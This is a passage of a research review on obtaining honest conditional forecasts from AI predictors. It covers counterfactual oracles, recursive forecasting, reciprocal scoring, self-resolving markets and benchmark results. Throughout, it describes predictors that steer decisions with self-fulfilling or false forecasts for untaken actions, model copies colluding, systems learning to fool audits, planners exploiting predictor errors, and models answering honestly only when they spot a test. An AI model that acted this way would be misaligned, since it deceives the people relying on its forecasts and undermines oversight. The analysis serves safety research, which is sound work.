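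Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on rewarding their *low-bandwidth oracle* only for its present answer, which it picks from a short list that people have judged safe. If the oracle also cared about later rewards, it could give a series of answers that were harmless one by one but dangerous together. Several oracles could do the same. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits but need ten bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. But if neither oracle has yet received its reward, the two might cooperate on a dangerous ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore settle the first oracle's reward before starting the second.

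Even so, the oracle could steer the outcome that determines its reward. If its reward is higher when the stock it names does well, it can name one that investors will buy because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for such an oracle are those where giving an answer can make an unlikely result likely.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, rewards the oracle only when its answer is hidden. In a small, randomly chosen share of cases, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automated process waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score. In the other cases, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers.

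In the fundraising example, the appeal has a 40% chance of success whenever the system hides the forecast, whatever the forecast was. The influence term is zero in every case that earns a reward, so even reinforcement learning trains the model to forecast 40%. This is an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read it, but once the hospital publishes it, the true chance is 50%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When a forecast was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones. If a company would earn 6 without a public forecast, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that forecast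 raises the profit to 7.8. The only public forecast that would be correct is 10.5. Across all the companies, the formula implies a typical error of about 4.4 on public forecasts, which further training can't reduce.

The gap closes for conditional forecasts if publishing them affects only the choice of treatment and not the results of each treatment. But as Armstrong and O'Rourke note, asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Suppose the hospital hides the forecasts for one patient in 100 and tosses a coin to choose that patient's treatment. Honest forecasts for both treatments then score highest, because the forecasts can't affect the coin. If patients have a 50% chance of recovery with one treatment and 25% with the other, the hospital loses about 12.5 recoveries per 10,000 patients. It couldn't use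 this method if one of the actions might be catastrophic.

The hospital must also do without any forecast in the hidden cases. If it asked a second oracle the same question and read the reply, the first oracle could anticipate this. It would then forecast what happens when people have read a forecast, which hiding the forecast was meant to prevent.

The design works well when a model moves from training to use, provided the model can't tell in advance whether the system will hide its answer. A model that announced 100% to sway donors would score an average of −0.60 on the hidden appeals, compared with −0.24 if it announced 40%, so training would keep correcting it. If developers trained the model on hidden answers and then published everything, that correction would stop. The model's behaviour would then depend on which procedure it had learned, as it would after training on historical records.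 The design also needs an automated scorer that the model can't manipulate.

### Retraining on conditional forecasts

Boeken and colleagues prove that developers can publish conditional forecasts, train on the results and still end up with correct forecasts. Suppose the first version of a model forecasts a 20% chance of recovery with treatment 1 and 25% with treatment 2, when the true figures are 50% and 25%. The hospital gives most patients treatment 2, but it gives some treatment 1, and half of those recover. When the developers refit the model to these results, its forecasts become 50% and 25%. One round is enough because a treatment's results don't depend on the forecasts. The unconditional forecast for the appeal, by contrast, approached 60% in ever smaller steps.

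Further rounds leave the forecasts unchanged. The forecasts also have the smallest possible error, even allowing for their effect on the hospital's choices, so the model couldn't reduce its error by steering those choices. And the model doesn't need to learn how the hospital makes them. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster can maximise its expected reward just by fitting the data in this way, as long as the reward scheme makes only correct forecasts optimal.

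The plain Brier score doesn't meet that condition, so developers who keep the model with the best Brier score could still end up with one that steers the world.

The theorem requires every treatment to have some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts, because refitting can't correct the forecast for a treatment that nobody receives. The theorem also assumes that the forecasts affect recovery only through the choice of treatment, which Boeken and colleagues admit may be hard to justify in practice. The model must also be able to represent the true probabilities, and there must be enough data to learn them.

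Because the data come from real use, the developers don't have to hope that a model trained on history will behave the same way once its forecasts matter, but this holds only for the kinds of decision that produced the data. The theorem identifies the forecasts that best fit the results of actions people have tried, not how a neural network will extrapolate to a new kind of decision. A model that was accurate on thousands of routine treatments could still misreport the likely results of an action that nobody would ever test.

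### Keeping consequences out of training

LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, wants to remove feedback about consequences from training altogether. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call this *consequence invariance* in *The Scientist AI*. Each update to the model must be the same whatever preferences anyone might have about the effects of its forecasts. This excludes both ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world results and training a model to improve its own future performance.

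*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives a stricter version, in which updates may depend only on a fixed dataset and the model's initial assumptions. The results of using a model must not train it or affect the choice of later models. This removes the influence term, but it also rules out the online training that led to 60% and the refitting that Boeken and colleagues describe. A developer that tried five versions in real hospitals and kept the one whose patients did best would break the rule.

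A model trained in this way still has to deal with its own influence when people use it. Fornasiere and colleagues recognise that a model that ignores its influence will make systematic errors, while one that takes it into account might choose self-fulfilling answers. They propose asking the model only hypothetical questions, such as how likely the appeal would be to succeed if the model's answer were 0%, 50% or 100%. The correct replies are 30%, 55% and 80%. From replies like these, a separate program could work out that 60% is the only figure that would still be correct once the model gave it as its answer.

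If several figures would stay correct, they suggest choosing between them without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the one that expresses the least certainty about the future. In the bank-run example, that would presumably mean announcing 60%, the figure closest to even odds, even though 10% would be equally correct and much better for the bank. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

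The safety theorem in *Safety from Honesty* covers the case where a model becomes dangerous even though training never rewarded it for its effects. The proof groups all possible models by how well they meet the training objective and considers what share of each group is dangerous. A model counts as dangerous if using it would raise the probability of a specified disaster above a set threshold, even with a filter that blocks answers predicted to cause harm. *Safety from Honesty* argues that the coordinated errors behind such a disaster are rare and that training could favour them only by accident. For example, if a disaster required 40 forecasts all to understate the danger, and each had an independent one-half chance of doing so, the chance that all 40 would is about one in a trillion.

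The paper addresses the move from training to use by measuring safety against the forecasts an ideal reasoner would make from the same data. A developer could then make the model safer by using more computation to bring it closer to that ideal, without collecting data from real use. But if the data don't reveal a hazard, the ideal reasoner will miss it too. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The method also requires developers to rewrite the training text so that it distinguishes facts from things people have claimed. The paper sets out requirements for this step but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

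The main uncertainty is how rare dangerous models are. A neural network's answers are not independent, because the same parameters produce all of them. A single learned rule, such as "give the forecast that will score best", could coordinate 40 errors at once. The theorem allows for accidental links between what training rewards and what is dangerous, but only under assumptions that keep those links weak. The argument is strong if steering takes many separate coincidences, but the calculation for independent errors is a poor guide to the risk if one simple rule is enough.

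That rule gives the same answers as honest forecasting on data that the model can't affect, so consequence-invariant training neither rewards nor penalises it. Scoring hidden answers would penalise it, as long as the model couldn't tell which answers were hidden. Developers could arguably add such tests without giving the model a reason to prefer one outcome over another, because a hidden forecast has no effect on events.

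## How can a forecast be rewarded when its outcome comes late or never?

A hospital can score a forecast about an infection within weeks. Forecasts about an election three months away or survival over ten years take much longer to check, and developers may want to reward the model sooner. They can have people or another model grade the answer on how good it looks. But training on such grades rewards the model for making its distant forecasts look convincing, even if it could make them accurate.

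Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, describes a hypothetical model called Requiem. In training, its developers scored it on real outcomes only for questions that resolved within about a month. Its one-month forecasts are better than the best human forecasters'. When users ask it in August about a presidential election in November, its reasoning is more polished than usual, but events don't unfold as it predicts, even on intermediate points it should have got right. Requiem may know enough to forecast the election well, but training never rewarded it for trying to forecast that far ahead.

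### Forecasting the next forecast

Arun's remedy is to replace the three-month forecast with three one-month forecasts.

| Date | What the model forecasts | What the developers score it against |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its own September forecast | The September forecast |
| 7 September | Its own October forecast | The October forecast |
| 7 October | The election | The result on 7 November |

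Every reward arrives within a month, so even a myopic model that cares about nothing later has a reason to forecast well.

The argument for honesty works backwards from the election. In October, the model's forecast is scored with an ordinary proper scoring rule, so it does best by giving its honest probability. Suppose that in September it thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, and expects a debate to change this to either 80% or 40%, with equal probability. Its best forecast of its October forecast is the average, 60%, which is also its honest probability in September. This average always matches its current honest probability, because a forecaster that expected its honest probability to rise on average should already have raised it. In August, the model can therefore expect its September forecast to be honest, so it again does best by giving its honest probability.

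The developers could penalise the squared difference between one forecast and the next. The average penalty would be 0.04 for a September forecast of 60% and 0.08 for one of 80%. If every forecast is honest, the average penalties along the chain add up to the average penalty the first forecast would have received if the developers had scored it directly on the result, which is 0.24 for a first forecast of 60%.

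Recursive forecasting closely resembles *temporal difference learning*, a family of reinforcement learning methods in which a program corrects its estimates using its own later estimates. The update formula is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate in the current situation and V(s′) is the estimate in the next one. R is any reward received in between, γ is the discount factor for later rewards, and α sets the size of the adjustment. In the election example, the estimates are successive forecasts, R is 0 and γ is 1. If the model's forecast was 60% in August and 80% in September, an α of 0.1 raises its forecast for situations like August's to 62%. At the last step, the election result replaces the next forecast.

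The formula treats the September forecast as a fixed target, so it contains only the accuracy term from the previous section. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same scores would bring back the influence term. If the September model read the August forecast and tended to repeat it, the August model could raise its score by giving a number that was easy to repeat.

Temporal difference learning is a way to make estimates more accurate. Arun mainly wants to get good forecasts from a model that can already make them, by explaining to it how the developers will score it and why honesty is its best policy. This might work even before the developers train the model on any chains.

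A reader of the online post *Higher order forecasts* suggested a similar chain for human forecasters, who may have little incentive to work on a question about 2050. The reply was that ordinary markets should already work this way in principle, since a trader who expects the price to rise next week can buy now and sell then.

### How a small bias grows

The argument for honesty at each step assumes that later forecasts will be honest. Suppose instead that the model is biased toward optimistic forecasts and correctly predicts that its later versions will be too. Arun represents this bias as a bonus proportional to the reported probability. If the bonus is 0.04 times the report and the developers use the Brier score, the model's best report is always two percentage points above the figure it expects to be scored against. The table shows the effect if the honest probability is 60% throughout.

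| Forecast | Average figure it is scored against | Report |
|---|---|---|
| October | 60% | 62% |
| September | 62% | 64% |
| August | 64% | 66% |

The August forecast is six points too high, whereas a forecast scored directly on the result would have been two points too high. Over twelve monthly steps, the error would reach 24 points. Error that comes from the model knowing too little about elections affects the chain only once, however many steps there are.

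Arun notes that the bias grows exponentially with the logarithmic score. Even so, the same bonus distorts the forecast less than it does with the Brier score. Each step adds 0.04 × p(1 − p), where p is the report, which is never more than one percentage point. For an event with a 1% chance, the August forecast would be about 1.1%, compared with 7% under the Brier score.

Training on the chain of monthly forecasts should reduce the bias, because each forecast is on average two points higher than the next. But honest forecasts also move as news arrives. If they typically move by 20 points a month, the developers would need about 400 questions for a two-point drift to reach two standard errors.

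### What the chain depends on

The last forecast must be scored on a trustworthy measurement of the outcome. Otherwise, the model could give any number, as long as it kept giving the same one. The problem is worst for questions about whether AI systems will seize control from people. A model might expect those systems to control the final reward, and so give the answer they would reward. Arun would use the method mainly for events that resolve well before any such takeover, including early warning signs such as the failure of measures meant to keep AI systems under control.

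The forecast must also have little effect on the outcome. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will stay cautious for the next six months. The model predicts that most will speed up, each company decides it would lose too much by slowing down alone, and the forecast comes true. Scoring the model in monthly steps doesn't remove its incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

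Developers should not train other systems to obtain favourable forecasts, either. If they reward a system whenever the forecasting model predicts that future audits will find nothing wrong with that system, it could learn to fool the audits, making the favourable forecast correct. Arun also worries that the model might collude with its later versions to make rewards easier to earn, but thinks it would be hard to do much harm just by answering the same question repeatedly.

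Finally, the model must believe that the developers will score it as promised. If it suspects that it is being tested and nobody will calculate the scores, it may go back to giving answers that look good. Developers therefore need a record of keeping such promises. Arun thinks the method might work almost as well if the model expected a reward only some of the time. The method wouldn't help with a model that wanted to please its users rather than earn rewards.

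The proposal includes no experiment, and no one seems to have tested it since. The argument that a model would forecast honestly is sound if the model seeks reward and trusts the developers, but nobody has shown that a real model would respond this way.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

A chain of forecasts needs an outcome at the end, so it can't be used for a treatment that the hospital never gives. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a method that needs no outcome. They divide forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster for coming close to the median forecast of the other group. A forecaster who expects the other group to aim for the truth does best by aiming for it too.

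Scoring a predictor against another group's median forecast removes the reason, described in earlier sections, to lie about untaken actions. Suppose a predictor reports 20% for treatment 1, and the other group's median is an honest 50%. The penalty is the squared difference, 0.09, whether or not the hospital gives treatment 1, so the predictor can't avoid it by steering the hospital to treatment 2.

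The principal can also ask directly what an action would cause. Karger and colleagues ask how many people would die of Covid-19 if the government required masks immediately and nothing else changed. This wording is meant to avoid confounding, such as when governments require masks because deaths are already high. Asking for the causal figure didn't help in the launch example, but it can help here because the score depends on how the other group answers the same causal question.

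Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters can agree on a wrong answer. If both groups report 20% for treatment 1, everyone gets a perfect score, and anyone who switches to an honest 50% loses 0.09. Unlike zero-sum scoring with the optimistic rule, reciprocal scoring doesn't reward a predictor for breaking such an agreement.

To illustrate the problem, Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if one forecaster always does the careful modelling and the others know it, only 500 million is stable. This assumes that everyone who models carefully reaches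 the same answer.

A forecaster with information that the other group lacks also has a reason to ignore it. The proposed solution is to use large groups. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding that information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Fifty copies of one AI model would help much less, because they would tend to miss the same things. Copies could also settle on the same wrong answer without communicating.

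Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about outcomes a few weeks ahead, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases. They randomly offered people prizes for good Brier scores, for matching a panel of expert forecasters (reciprocal scoring), or by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (−0.51 against −0.61) but still better than the lottery (−0.32).

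These results show that people can forecast well when their reward depends on matching experts. But the researchers offered the experts prizes for accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when neither group's reward depends on the real outcomes.

A second study came closer to that case. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would affect US deaths from Covid-19. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The forecasters' median prediction for total US deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. In a survey afterwards, 7 of the 19 who responded said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

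### Markets that settle on the last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use later forecasters as a substitute for the truth. Predictors report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports. After each report, the organiser ends the market with a small fixed probability. The last few predictors get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for improving on the report before theirs, with the final report taking the place of the outcome. If the previous report was q′, the predictor says q and the final report is z, the predictor earns

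z × ln(q/q′) + (1 − z) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

A predictor that raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final report is 80% and loses 0.26 if it is 30%.

A predictor might mislead the later predictor whose report determines its score. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the first predictor's evidence points to a 49% chance, but different evidence would have pointed to 99%. The next predictor has almost no other information and believes the first one's report. If the next report is the final one, the first predictor gets a logarithmic score of −0.693 for honestly reporting 49% and a higher score of −0.055 for falsely reporting 99%, because the next predictor then also reports about 99%.

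The flat fee addresses this by always keeping several reports between a paid predictor and the final report. If those reports contain enough independent evidence, they outweigh the lie. If the final report were always right, saying 99% would earn −2.35 on average.

The paper's formula shows how many reports might be enough. Suppose each predictor has run one test that is right 80% of the time. If 21 more reports follow a lie, the lie can change the average final forecast by less than one percentage point. An organiser who also wanted about 20 scored reports would give the market a 1 in 41 chance of ending after each report. Each predictor would then have about a 60% chance of being scored.

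Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium if enough reports follow. The proof assumes that the predictors are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence whose errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Copies of one AI model are unlikely to meet the last condition. If they all wrongly learned that treatment 1 works 20% of the time, later reports would repeat the mistake instead of correcting it.

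Dishonest equilibria also exist. If all the predictors repeat the same number, none of them gains by changing their report, but everyone after the first earns nothing, so this is less attractive than honesty. The predictors could also all swap "yes" and "no" and earn as much as if they were honest. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such a swap too unlikely to matter in practice, which is reasonable if the predictors are strangers but less so if they are copies of a model that share a goal.

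The paper does not test the market, and it reports mixed results from experiments on related methods. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The researchers settled it at its final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but this doesn't support settling markets without outcomes, because the traders expected the real results to determine their pay.

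Developers could keep forecasts from either method closer to the truth by mixing in questions that do resolve and scoring those on the outcome. This works only if the predictors can't tell which questions will resolve, but a capable model could probably guess that nobody will try a treatment that looks disastrous.

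## How well do present language models make conditional forecasts?

On ordinary questions about future events, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best language model had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

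On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems would not overtake its professional forecasters until mid-2027.

These results are better evidence that AI systems match superforecasters than that they beat them. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens the tournament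 wins to exhibition results.

Language models' skill on ordinary questions has not fully carried over to conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with researchers at the institute, reports that the researchers tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't entirely understand the concept. The researchers expected gradual improvement. They still rated the systems below top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

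### Do the probabilities fit together?

A principal can check some conditional forecasts without waiting for any outcome, because the probabilities have to obey

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that the hospital will choose treatment 1, and a 50% chance that the patient will recover if it does. The chance of both should be 25%, but the model gives 35%. Anyone who could bet at these prices could make a certain profit. They would sell a $1 bet on both events for 35 cents and buy a $1 bet on recovery given treatment 1 for 50 cents, with a refund if the hospital chooses treatment 2. They would also pay 25 cents for a bet that returns 50 cents if the hospital chooses treatment 1.

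| What happens | Bet sold on both | Bet on recovery given treatment 1 | Bet on treatment 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1, patient recovers | −65¢ | +50¢ | +25¢ | +10¢ |
| Treatment 1, patient dies | +35¢ | −50¢ | +25¢ | +10¢ |
| Treatment 2 | +35¢ | 0 | −25¢ | +10¢ |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market maker using the logarithmic score. It counts a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, which corresponds to giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The forecasts above would guarantee a profit of about 0.012, so they narrowly fail. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed this check on 41% of the question sets built from prediction markets and 66% of those built from news articles.

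Forecasters that violated this rule more also tended to be less accurate. The correlation between violations and squared error was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The sample of models was small, and part of the correlation may reflect that better models do better at everything. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to fit particular rules, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

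A consistency check also can't expose the most important lie here, a false forecast for the treatment that won't be given. Suppose the hospital will choose the treatment with the higher forecast, and a predictor reports a 20% chance of recovery for treatment 1 and 25% for treatment 2, when its honest forecast for treatment 1 is 50%. The hospital won't give treatment 1, so the predictor can truthfully put the chance of "treatment 1 and recovery" at zero. That is consistent with both 20% and 50%, since zero times either is zero.

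### Forecasting the effect of a change

In a simulated world, researchers can see the results of both actions. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) copied a saved game of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, made one change, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and played on. Because they imposed the change themselves, the outcome can be used to score a causal forecast. Nine models forecast the altered games, and each model's average Brier score was 0.013 to 0.062 better with information about the change. The paper presents these runs as demonstrations rather than a full test.

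*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with the same game, had less encouraging results. It tested how well eleven models predicted the size of such effects, with a score of 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for predicting no effect. In the main setting, every model scored below zero. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which had little or no relevant effect, as for real ones.

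Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to skill at predicting the effects of edits. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities in unedited games, but only eighth at predicting the direction of an edit's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on effect sizes by itself and +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. This suggests that at least some of the failure came from not knowing how the game works, and a hospital's predictor might have the same trouble with an unfamiliar treatment.

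In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) had ten models forecast the effects of business decisions in simulated bank call centres, such as moving staff between shifts or introducing an AI voice agent. On average, every model predicted the direction of each effect correctly, but all overstated the size of several. They overestimated the rise in repeat calls under a voice agent roughly five-fold. That figure deserves some caution because the call records behind the simulator contain no data on voice agents, so the researchers had to assume the agents' effects. The models' ranking closely matched their ranking on 33 real organisational changes, which is better evidence that the test measures something useful.

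The outcomes of untried actions may be even harder to forecast. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) imposes known effects on simulated data. Leading language models had the highest overall skill on it, but they did less well on novel futures, and their skill fell further as more conditions changed together.

None of these forecasts determined which change the researchers made. Siddiqui and Perera had each model choose a plan for the call centre, but scored every model's forecasts on the same fixed list of changes. A model gains nothing by overreacting to a placebo edit, so the errors look like failures of skill. These errors also make dishonesty harder to detect, since a forecast that is 30 points too low could be a lie or a mistake.

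### Predicting the results of research

AI developers can use conditional forecasts to choose which experiments to run, because they can think of far more than they can carry out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than random guessing at predicting which of two research ideas would work better.

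Newer models do much better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Five models then saw each program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Over 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction 82% of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual results (1 would be a perfect linear fit). The weakest model, Kimi K3, predicted the right direction 69% of the time, with an R² of 0.13.

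All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average. The call-centre forecasts were too high, and Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models overestimated the effects in social-science experiments. A principal therefore can't correct the forecasts by scaling them all by the same factor.

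Some studies have models predict the results of social-science experiments without estimating effect sizes or probabilities. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT reads a description of an experiment and picks its conclusion from three versions. This tests whether a model can recognise a result, but a principal needs more than that from a conditional forecast.

Bansal and colleagues came closer to testing honesty when they checked whether models favoured their own ideas. Three of the five models had proposed the ideas. A model's forecasts for its own ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations higher relative to the other models' forecasts (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). This is good evidence against a large bias of that kind. But the forecasts did not decide which ideas the researchers tried, so a model could not have used them to get its own ideas chosen.

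*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) found that forecasts helped in choosing which experiments to run. Giving models lessons from earlier experiments in the same research environment raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. With a fixed budget for choosing experiments, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with these lessons and 11.6% larger with lessons from other environments. Such gains would have been unlikely if the models had consistently steered the choice toward predictable failures. But better choices on average don't show that the forecasts for rejected experiments were honest, because those forecasts can't be checked, just as the hospital can't check its forecast for the treatment it didn't give.

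### Training and testing on past events

Developers can train models on past events instead of waiting for new outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned small models on comparisons between research ideas with known results, and they matched or beat much larger models. Reinforcement learning on resolved questions rewards only accuracy, but it doesn't show how a model will behave once its forecasts affect events.

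Past events are also an unreliable test, because a model may remember the answer. Siddiqui and Perera describe research in which GPT-4o recalled exact economic figures from its training data. Removing names didn't help, because the model could work out the company, quarter and year of an anonymised earnings call from minimal context. They disguised the events in their own 33 real cases and checked whether the models recognised them. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoids the problem by using only questions that are still open when the forecasts are submitted.

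Leaked answers are especially misleading for conditional forecasts. A model that remembers which treatment a hospital gave a patient and how the patient fared will score very well on forecasts for that treatment. It has no result to remember for the treatment the patient didn't get, so its score doesn't measure how well it would compare the two.

Even without leaks, choosing the model with the best past score can favour dishonest forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that many questions from one period depend on the same event, such as an election. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, and every question in a test resolves "yes" if she wins and "no" if she loses. An honest forecaster that gives 60% each time has an expected Brier score of −0.24, while a reckless one that gives 100% each time has an expected score of −0.40. But the reckless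 forecaster scores better whenever the candidate wins, so a developer who keeps the top scorer will choose it 60% of the time. To reduce this risk, the developer needs questions from periods when outcomes depend on different events, not just more questions about the same election.

### Do models shade forecasts that decide the action?

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model skews its forecasts when people will use them to choose an action. Hudson's small networks did learn to steer decisions, but only because their training deliberately included an incentive to do so. The question already matters in practice because at least one commercial product makes such forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the product's documentation, directs customers who control the condition, such as which supplier to pick, to a separate function that forecasts the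 outcome under each option.

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues sketched a test of whether a model chooses self-fulfilling forecasts that are easy to get right. Researchers would tell the model that they will try to do whatever it says, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They would look for a bias toward simple experiments, whose results are easy to predict. Then they would repeat the question, but tell the model that they will ignore its answer. The test wouldn't reveal a false forecast about an action that nobody takes, because the self-fulfilling forecasts it looks for might all come true.

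Researchers could cover that case with a small change. They could ask for forecasts for treatments 1 and 2 and say that the hospital will give whichever looks better. In a separate conversation, they could ask the same question but say that the hospital will toss a coin.

| Type of predictor | Reports if the hospital follows the forecasts | Reports if the hospital tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% and 25% | 50% and 25% |
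| Seeks the best accuracy score | 20% and 25% | 50% and 25% |

Researchers don't need to know the true chances to make this comparison, and an ordinary mistake about treatment 1 should appear in both columns. They would have to repeat the comparison over many cases, because a model's answers vary from one conversation to the next. In a game like Freeciv, they could also play out the rejected option and measure how wrong its forecast was.

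A model might pass only because it never learned to seek a high score. To find out what training does, researchers would have to train some models on scores for the chosen actions only and others under one of the safer schemes, then compare their forecasts. They would also need to make the two versions of the question hard to recognise as a test, since a model could answer honestly just because it recognised the test.

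Asking a model whether it would bias its forecasts is a poor substitute for testing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would lie under pressure. The predictions correlated only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about itself did just as well, at 0.28. The models also described themselves too favourably.

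## What would honest conditional forecasts be used for, and what could still go wrong?

If a capable AI system gave an honest forecast for every action anyone asked about, developers could use the forecasts to train other AI systems or block dangerous outputs. People could use them to choose plans, and one proposal uses them to build AI agents that accept correction. Any of these uses could still fail, because an honest forecast may be mistaken, hard to understand, or about a different question from the one that matters.

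### Rewarding actions by their predicted results

Suppose a developer is training an AI planner to propose medical treatments. A hospital can't give one patient two alternative treatments and compare the results, so the developer rewards each proposal according to a predictor's forecast of the patient's chance of recovery under that treatment. If the predictor forecasts a 50% chance with treatment 1 and a 25% chance with treatment 2, the planner learns to propose treatment 1.

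The planner also learns from the forecasts for untaken actions. If the predictor falsely reports 20% for treatment 1, the planner may keep proposing treatment 2 for later patients. Hudson has sketched an experiment to demonstrate that such forecasts would train the planner to favour predictable actions, the danger described earlier. In it, researchers would keep selecting the predictors with the best accuracy scores until the predictors learned to steer decisions. People would then use those predictors' forecasts to judge a second system's actions.

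With competition and limited random choice, predictors might still misstate how bad the excluded actions are, but a planner can learn to avoid an action without knowing exactly how bad it is.

A planner that searches for high forecasts will also pick proposals whose chances the predictor has overestimated by honest mistake. For example, if every proposal has a true 50% chance of success and the forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the proposal with the highest forecast is the one with the largest upward error.

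| Proposals compared | Average forecast for the best-looking one | Its true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 100 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% |

The search raises the planner's reward without helping patients. A predictor with information about how good such proposals usually are could correct for this by moving extreme forecasts toward the average. This correction becomes harder once the planner learns which features of a proposal mislead the predictor, because it will then produce proposals unlike those the correction was based on.

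Bengio raised this problem in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A planner much smarter than the predictor could find proposals that the predictor gets wrong, much as people find "jailbreak" prompts that get past a chatbot's restrictions. His answer is to have the predictor also estimate how reliable each probability is, and to reject any question on which its answer is unreliable. This would help with errors that the predictor can recognise. But the same network would produce both the forecast and the reliability estimate, so a planner could look for proposals on which both are wrong. Bengio also wants to train the planner by the same principles as the predictor, so that it has no incentive to search for such mistakes.

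### Blocking harmful answers

A predictor can also act as a guardrail. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system in which a user submits a statement and the predictor estimates the probability that it is true. Before releasing that figure, a surrounding program asks for two more forecasts:

- the chance of harm if the system releases the figure
- the chance of harm if it releases nothing

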